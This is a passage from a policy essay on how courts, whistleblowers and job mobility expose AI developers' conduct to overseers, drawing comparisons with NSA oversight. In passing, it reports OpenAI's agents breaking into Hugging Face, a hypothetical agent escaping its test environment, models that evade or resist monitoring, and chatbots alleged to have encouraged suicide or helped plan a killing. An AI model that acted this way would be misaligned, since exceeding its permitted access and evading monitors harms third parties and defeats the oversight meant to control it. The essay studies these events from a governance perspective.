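AI developers have no comparable privilege of their own. A company can object that a document contains trade secrets, but a judge will often order it to produce the document anyway and limit who may read it.

### The chatbot injury suits

People who say that a chatbot harmed them usually start with better evidence than Wikimedia had, because the conversation is in the user's own account. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he wrote about killing himself, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father could say how often particular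 words came up in the chats, whereas the target of an NSA intercept has no such record. A death is also a concrete injury, and most families suing over such deaths have done so in state courts, where federal standing rules do not apply.

The first family to sue OpenAI over a suicide filed in August 2025. By 1 December 2026, Focal News counted 33 coordinated suits against the company before one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman. That count excludes cases in other courts or against other developers. The claims go beyond suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, has announced suits over mental health harms. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

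A central dispute before Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a similar question in a mother's suit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that early stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The ruling does not bind California courts, but it let a similar case proceed to discovery.

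Some claims will not survive a motion to dismiss. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In another case, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action against Elon Musk's company xAI, brought by women over sexual deepfakes of them made with its chatbot, Grok.

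Plaintiffs do much worse when the evidence they need is inside the company. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through engineers who had left xAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to take xAI's secrets. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Lin did not allow another attempt. xAI faced a milder form of the difficulty in *Clapper*, because a plaintiff needs some facts about what the defendant did before a court will let it look for more.

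### Chat logs, internal messages and a diary

Discovery has been extensive in the copyright cases. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so lawyers for the *Times* and other plaintiffs could look for copied text. OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant and that the order intruded on its users' privacy. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

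Authors suing AI companies have used discovery to find out how the companies obtained books for training. In the case against Anthropic, internal records showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In a similar case against Meta, court filings included messages in which employees discussed using a pirate library. California's expert report on frontier AI found the industry opaque about data acquisition, among other areas, and these plaintiffs learned more about it than most regulators had asked to know. They asked because copying books without permission can be illegal, but they had no comparable reason to ask how the companies tested their models for dangerous abilities.

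*Musk v. Altman* brought out evidence about OpenAI's leaders even though Musk lost. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. Emails among the founders became public, along with parts of Brockman's diary. In a 2017 entry, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, answered questions under oath about a memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Other witnesses testified about the company's safety practices.

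The trial lasted three weeks. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley spoke about the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, and Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims.

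If the judge could have settled the question of timing before the trial, the public would have heard much less of this testimony. Musk runs a competitor, and OpenAI said he sued to undercut its growth. He wanted Altman off OpenAI's board and damages paid to its charitable arm, so his lawyers concentrated on broken promises and personal enrichment. The safety testimony came out mainly where it helped that argument.

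### How companies keep evidence out of public view

Few plaintiffs can afford to persist with a lawsuit as Elon Musk has. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' case, about three months before the trial was due. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including the mother whose Florida suit had survived a motion to dismiss, on undisclosed terms. A settlement usually means that no court decides whether the product was dangerous and that much of the evidence stays private, but it would be unreasonable to expect bereaved parents to turn down compensation so that the public can read a company's emails.

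Even without a settlement, most of what lawyers see in discovery never becomes public. Courts issue protective orders that restrict who may read sensitive documents and forbid using them for anything except the lawsuit. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations could help a regulator estimate how often people ask for help with dangerous tasks, but the plaintiffs' lawyers cannot simply pass them on. Documents usually become public when lawyers file them with the court to support an argument, and a company can ask the judge to seal those too. Judges sometimes refuse. In the authors' case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that the company's request to seal material was designed to avoid bad publicity rather than to protect it from competitors.

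Arbitration can keep a dispute out of court. OpenAI's terms of use for American consumers send most disputes to a private arbitrator, with no jury or public hearing, and bar users from suing as a group. Such clauses do not normally bind someone who never accepted the terms, such as the victim of a shooting, and companies cannot always enforce them against users. For example, a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, although Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the same judge threw out their antitrust claim.

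Cost is a further obstacle. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a group of writers who had sued six companies, including Anthropic, Google and xAI, in a single case must now sue each one separately. They may have to argue over documents six times.

AI developers are easier to sue than the NSA, but the public learns most when a plaintiff has a personal injury, enough evidence to start, money for years of litigation and no wish to settle. Few plaintiffs meet all these conditions, and those who do have no particular reason to care about the risks that most concern an overseer.

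### What overseers can use

State attorneys general come closest to suing on the public's behalf. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, after Florida sued it in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. An attorney general can generally bring such a case without showing a personal injury, can seek financial penalties, and is not bound by the arbitration clauses that users accept.

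Most of the states' examples concern violence, suicide, bad medical advice and the collection of children's data. Many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over social media. But the complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If these cases reach discovery, the states could obtain internal records about the break-in, which California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

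A lawsuit over false safety claims, however, depends on what the company chose to say, so a developer that promises less in public gives the states less to sue over. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce this problem by requiring safety frameworks, which a court can compare with what the company did.

Lawsuits are probably most useful to an overseer as a way to check what a developer has told it. A regulator that received a reassuring report can compare it with emails and testimony from a later trial. Executives who know this have a reason to make the report accurate, and employees have a reason to think about how their messages would look in court. This could also make employees less willing to write down their worries.

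Lawsuits are much less useful as a warning, because the information can come out years late. The *New York Times* waited about two years for the order giving it the chat logs. Jurors in *Musk v. Altman* heard in 2026 about decisions that OpenAI's founders had made in 2017. The RAISE Act, by contrast, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A regulator deciding whether a model needs more safeguards this month cannot wait for a trial, which would mostly cover older models anyway.

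Courts also hear only about risks that someone can sue over. A person who fears a future disaster would probably fail in federal court for the same reason the *Clapper* plaintiffs did. When a company deploys a model internally, no customer has a transcript to show a judge, so a plaintiff would struggle even to describe what had gone wrong. Lawyers would need someone inside the company to tell them where to look. The attorneys general already use whistleblowers' accounts to argue that OpenAI knew about the dangers of its products.

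## Employees who speak to journalists and legislators

An insider can warn an overseer long before a lawsuit would reveal the same facts. How many insiders do so depends partly on what they risk. An NSA analyst who gives a reporter a classified document risks prison, while an AI researcher who calls their employer reckless mostly risks losing their job and a large amount of money.

### What intelligence staff risk

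Even a small leak can bring a long sentence under the Espionage Act. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a news website one classified report about hacking that Russia carried out before the 2016 election. The FBI arrested her in June 2017. She pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months, which was then the longest sentence a federal court had imposed for a leak to the press. She left prison after about four years.

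People who speak to journalists can lose their careers even if they avoid prison. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, believed the agency had wasted money on a failed data-analysis project and dropped a cheaper one that protected privacy better. He told his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators before he spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. Their case collapsed a year later, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. By then he had lost his job and security clearance and was working in an Apple Store.

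Losing a security clearance usually ends an intelligence career, because the agencies and their contractors require employees to hold one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review an agency's reasons for revoking a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but retaliation may be hard for an employee to prove.

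Intelligence staff still cannot speak freely after they resign. Those who handle the most sensitive material promise, for life, to let the government review what they write about their work before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without this review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it, even though the government had not claimed in court that the book contained secrets.

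Intelligence staff have a lawful route to legislators. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who decides whether it is credible, and it can then go to the two intelligence committees. In 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The committees received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. The White House released its record of the call, so anyone could compare the complaint with the record. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

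Staff may not know they have whistleblower rights. In August 2026 an inspector general found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack provisions on these rights (Wagner, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, 2026). The Trump administration was then considering a standard non-disclosure agreement for the whole government. In response, Democrats from Virginia proposed letting federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for violating such an agreement (Wagner, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026).

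### What AI staff risk

Criticising an AI developer is not a crime, and an employee can describe a company's attitude to risk without revealing trade secrets. The employer can still dismiss the employee or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Few companies train frontier models, so someone who leaves one under suspicion may struggle to find similar work. Employees on work visas who are dismissed can also lose their right to stay in the country.

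Shares are the more unusual source of pressure. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that shares make up much of the pay at many leading developers. Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares except in sales that the company organises. An employee whose shares are worth a fortune on paper may therefore need the company's cooperation to get any of the money.

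Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

Journalists exposed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then told former employees that they would keep their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone could keep people quiet. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining about confidentiality agreements across the industry.

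California's SB 53 forbids developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. But confidentiality agreements remain common. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that broad agreements deter people from speaking even when no court would enforce them. Employees often do not know which parts are void. Financial regulators dealt with this by making it an offence to impose such an agreement at all, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. The AI bills before Congress would only stop a developer from enforcing an agreement after somebody has spoken.

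### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

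Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not dismiss it as fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities.

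He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). He decided to leave partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The day after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Another researcher still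 at the company wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years.

An NSA employee who publicly confirmed a former colleague's account of a classified programme would risk prosecution. Hubinger could do the equivalent under his own name while still running a research team. But Coxon and Hubinger gave their judgement of a danger. Coxon's argument did not depend on either company having broken a law, and he did not try to prove that one had.

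### How Congress responded

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the response as broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and as including lawmakers who rarely engage with the subject. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had already mentioned such a bill in July, so Coxon did not prompt it.

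Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee on AI. Several members thought that idea had a decent chance if Democrats won the House.

Solender reported on 11 September that the House would sit for only four more days before the November election, and that its Republican leaders showed no urgency about AI. Their only related plan for the following week was a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a subject for 2027. One senior Democrat on a congressional committee said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

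By 5 October, Congress had still "proven inactive", according to the Associated Press story *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (ABC News, 2026). President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and signed an agreement that mostly left companies to police themselves.

The companies reacted faster. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, and Amodei and Altman promised access for outside evaluators. This was not all due to Coxon, because more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for a slower pace.

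Coxon then took his case to New York City Council, which held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October. The council also called Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other insiders to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. One proposal before the council would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies incur. The council has far less power over AI developers than Congress does, but it was willing to question insiders and company representatives on the same day.

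### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the same time. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine what happened. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

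The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and gave their accounts on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes those accounts. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but that the company's head of safety told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

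Balesni gave a similar account. OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any, and the letter described how he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. OpenAI told Wang that she had read an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access. All three denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

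OpenAI denied that it had punished the three safety researchers for their views. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and let staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere.

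Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and METR declined to comment. A company may have good reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, and an employee can both raise genuine safety concerns and break a sensible rule. But if Korbak's account is accurate, it is troubling, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator needs to know exactly what they may say. The three wrote that their dismissals were already making former colleagues afraid to speak, which could be true whatever OpenAI's motive was.

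OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, such as fraud against shareholders. However, many of the gravest AI risks involve no lawbreaking. A developer can legally train a model that its own staff fear they will not be able to control, and an employee who reports this to a regulator may have no protection. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment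 and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing federal law would have protected that person.

Federal employees have had wider protection for decades. They can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. New York State has a similar rule for private employees, but most states do not. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties, would apply this standard to AI companies nationwide. The table compares it with SB 53.

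| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Dangers they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
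| Violations they can report | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law connected with AI |
| Where they can report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53's high threshold excludes many serious problems. If an AI agent broke into one company's servers, the incident would probably not meet the threshold unless an employee could reasonably link it to a much larger disaster. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees their employer ignore its framework can report the violation without showing that anyone is in danger.

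The federal bill's weak point is its condition that the company must have failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition and that the bill does not define it. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Anthropic, for example, could point to its safety teams, evaluations and published risk reports. Coxon complained that this kind of work was not enough, so he could lose his protection if it were judged an appropriate response.

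Coxon could also have had difficulty with the word "specific". In cases brought by federal employees, courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Human extinction is serious enough, but a forecast that it may happen within a decade, by an unknown route, is not very specific. A report that a named model had evaded its monitors in a particular test would fit the standard much better.

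Neither law would have protected Coxon's posts on X or an interview with a journalist. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, and to protect people who work for outside evaluators. A METR researcher who finds that a developer misled a regulator is usually not the developer's employee or contractor, so the bill would not cover them.

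The bill would probably help most in disputes like the one at OpenAI. An employee would need to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The three researchers might still have struggled to win a claim, because the bill does not list METR as a protected channel, although it does protect raising the same concerns with a supervisor. The bill is also unclear about compensation for lost shares, which can be worth far more than back pay.

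Congress has made little progress on the whistleblower bill. The Senate referred it to its health, education, labour and pensions committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the watchdog group POGO (2026) reported on 18 September that the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor. Negotiators will therefore probably work from the Senate committee's text, without a floor debate in which senators could add the amendment. The whistleblower bill itself will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

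### Opinions and evidence

AI insiders can speak much more freely than intelligence staff, but so far they have given the public mainly opinions, partly because disclosing evidence carries more legal risk than sharing opinions. Coxon could describe his fears without revealing a trade secret, but publishing internal test results would have exposed him to a lawsuit. Snowden, by contrast, broke the law and released documents that outsiders could read for themselves.

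Insiders' warnings that a technology is dangerous still deserve attention, because insiders know the most about it. Coxon gave up money to express his opinion, and Hubinger's was awkward for his own employer. But people who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried than average to begin with, and colleagues who talk every day can share the same mistake. A figure of "more than 10 per cent" is one person's estimate, and an overseer has no way to check it.

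A legislature can do little with such numbers, as the New York hearing showed. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". The council could not have learned from a precise figure which safeguards OpenAI lacked.

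Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is much more useful because an overseer can follow it up. A committee could ask for the company's research plans, question the people responsible for them and compare their answers with what Anthropic tells the public. Congress can demand such documents, but the responses to Coxon that Solender lists are bills, a proposed committee and calls for a special session. In the Ukraine case, by contrast, the officer's complaint went to an inspector general whose job was to find out whether it was credible.

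The best evidence about the Hugging Face break-in came from cooperation between insiders and evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records with Korbak's help. NPR credits their report with showing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Although OpenAI set limits on the investigation, its findings did not rest on one employee's judgement. If the dismissals make OpenAI's staff more cautious with evaluators, overseers may lose more than they gained from Coxon's resignation.

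## Staff who move between firms

An AI researcher who loses faith in one developer can often find similar work at another, and may get a pay rise for moving. An NSA analyst in the same position has few comparable employers. Secretly intercepting other people's communications is a crime for almost anyone except a government, so no American company can lawfully compete with the NSA. Foreign governments do the same work, but joining one can be illegal. In 2021 three former members of the American intelligence services and military agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million between them to avoid prosecution over hacking they had done for a company in the United Arab Emirates.

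Contractors are a partial exception. Companies such as Booz Allen Hamilton supply staff who work on the agencies' own systems, and employees can usually keep a security clearance when moving between contractors. The *Washington Post* estimated in 2010 that 265,000 of the 854,000 people with top-secret clearances were contractors. Snowden left the CIA for Dell and then Booz Allen, and he worked on NSA contracts at both.

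Whichever firm employs them, though, intelligence contractors' staff still work for the same group of agencies, all of which require a clearance. AI researchers don't need a clearance to work, and a developer that dismisses one cannot stop a competitor from hiring them.

### Non-compete agreements

In many industries, employers slow such moves with a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has long refused to enforce these. With a few exceptions, California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids non-competes in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored". A companion provision, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, makes it a civil violation for an employer even to try to enforce one, including when the employee signed it and worked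 in another state. There is no equivalent national rule. The Federal Trade Commission has given up its attempt at a general ban, according to White & Case's *Global Non-Compete Resource Center*.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the law is less generous to departing employees. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains that a British court will enforce a non-compete only if the employer shows that it is reasonable. Many people obey clauses that may be unenforceable, because whoever loses in court usually pays the other side's legal costs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months. According to TechSpot, former DeepMind employees told Business Insider that the company used six-month restrictions for many people on important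 projects such as its Gemini models, and year-long ones for senior researchers. Some spent the time on "garden leave", with full pay but unable to work.

On 9 October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised a law to stop non-competes from obstructing recruitment, saying that some companies had gone "too far" (James (2026), in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). In September, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff had published an open letter from 20 founders objecting to non-competes, garden leave and long notice periods. The government will also look at notice periods (Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*).

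Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to respond to a ban on non-competes by using garden leave more. A non-compete applies only to competitors, so it should not stop a DeepMind researcher from joining Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing. But someone on garden leave is still an employee and generally cannot start any other job. A ban that led companies to impose longer garden leave could therefore slow the institute's hiring from DeepMind.

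### How often researchers move

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Together, these three competitors hired about 60 per cent.

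Zeki also compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost. In an older report, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention, the share of employees hired over the previous two years who were still at the company.

| Developer | Retention of recent hires, 2025 report | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
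| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind comes second on one measure and last on the other. Timing explains part of the difference, since its ratio was about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023. But the second measure also depends heavily on growth. If two companies each lose five people, one that hires 110 scores 22 and one that hires ten scores 2. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152 per cent a year, against 27 per cent at DeepMind, so the measure favours Anthropic.

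Zeki's figures leave out managers and executives, and may miss people who publish little about themselves. SignalFire's report is from May 2025, before much of the recent turmoil. Neither source separates out safety researchers, the people an overseer would most like to follow.

### What overseers gain from movement

Leading developers now hire from one small pool of researchers, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them as a single connected ecosystem. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini work, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Such researchers bring knowledge of what worked and what failed at their last employer, including unpublished methods. This knowledge matters more as companies publish less. Nolan recounts a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive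 papers and made it harder to publish research exposing weaknesses in its products.

Someone who has worked at two developers, as Jacob Coxon had, can also compare their safeguards. Nobody could offer the surveillance court such a comparison. When the NSA claimed that the court's rules covered only "archived" records, no engineer from a rival agency was available to say whether that was a normal way to describe a database. Embedded evaluators could compare AI developers too, though less easily if the developers stop them from working at two companies at once.

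Staff who object to a firm's conduct can also move to another firm instead of staying silent or becoming unemployed. Jan Leike helped lead the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks to do similar work. Thomas Drake, the NSA official who ended up working in an Apple Store, had no comparable agency to join.

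Government bodies that test AI models recruit from the companies that develop them. Britain's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in 2024. Like the former intelligence employees who work for congressional committees, these recruits may be too sympathetic to their old colleagues. But a tester who came from OpenAI will also examine models from Anthropic and Google, where they have fewer friends.

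### What a company loses when its critics leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. One of his examples was Nigeria's railways, which went on performing badly even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to force an improvement. The railways could survive without those customers because they had public money.

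An AI developer can lose its critics in the same way. When Leike left, OpenAI lost a senior manager who had been arguing for more computing power for safety research, and it dissolved his team. A company that hires several people for each one who leaves can replace the labour fairly easily, and may find the new staff easier to manage.

Hirschman also thought that protest works better when people can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used that threat against an overseer, after the company's board, which was responsible for holding its executives to account, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within five days of the dismissal the board agreed to reinstate him. Mobility gives staff more power to get what they want, even when, as in this case, their overseers want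 something else.

Some staff still protest from inside their companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers putting pressure on their own employers. At DeepMind's London office, 1,200 employees are due to vote on whether a union should represent them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want the right to refuse some work on ethical grounds, and that much of their concern is about military uses. But some people leave because they have already tried protesting. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, reports complaints that leaders listened carefully and promised changes, then did nothing.

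Constant movement can also spread mistakes. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies have exchanged staff and ideas ever since. If researchers at both trust a particular safety test, it may only be because they learned it from the same people. Intelligence agencies made this kind of error before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Several Western services believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and American analysts relied heavily on a German intelligence source who turned out to be lying. The Senate intelligence committee later blamed "group think". An AI overseer that recruits only from the leading developers may acquire their mistaken assumptions as well as their expertise.

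### Lawsuits, shares and public pay

California lets people change jobs freely, but they cannot take their employer's secrets with them. The distinction is hard to police, as xAI's failed suit against OpenAI showed. xAI alleged that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave OpenAI's interviewers a presentation about training methods for its Grok 4 model, using slides marked "confidential". Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring, and that the label might have referred to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process secret. She held that even if Li did reveal trade secrets, a company that passively receives them has not misappropriated them.

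The person who moves has less protection. xAI had already sued Li separately (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). When xAI asked for more time to investigate its case against OpenAI, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). A cautious engineer will therefore take no documents to a new job, so an overseer who hires one gets someone who knows which questions to ask but cannot produce the old employer's test results.

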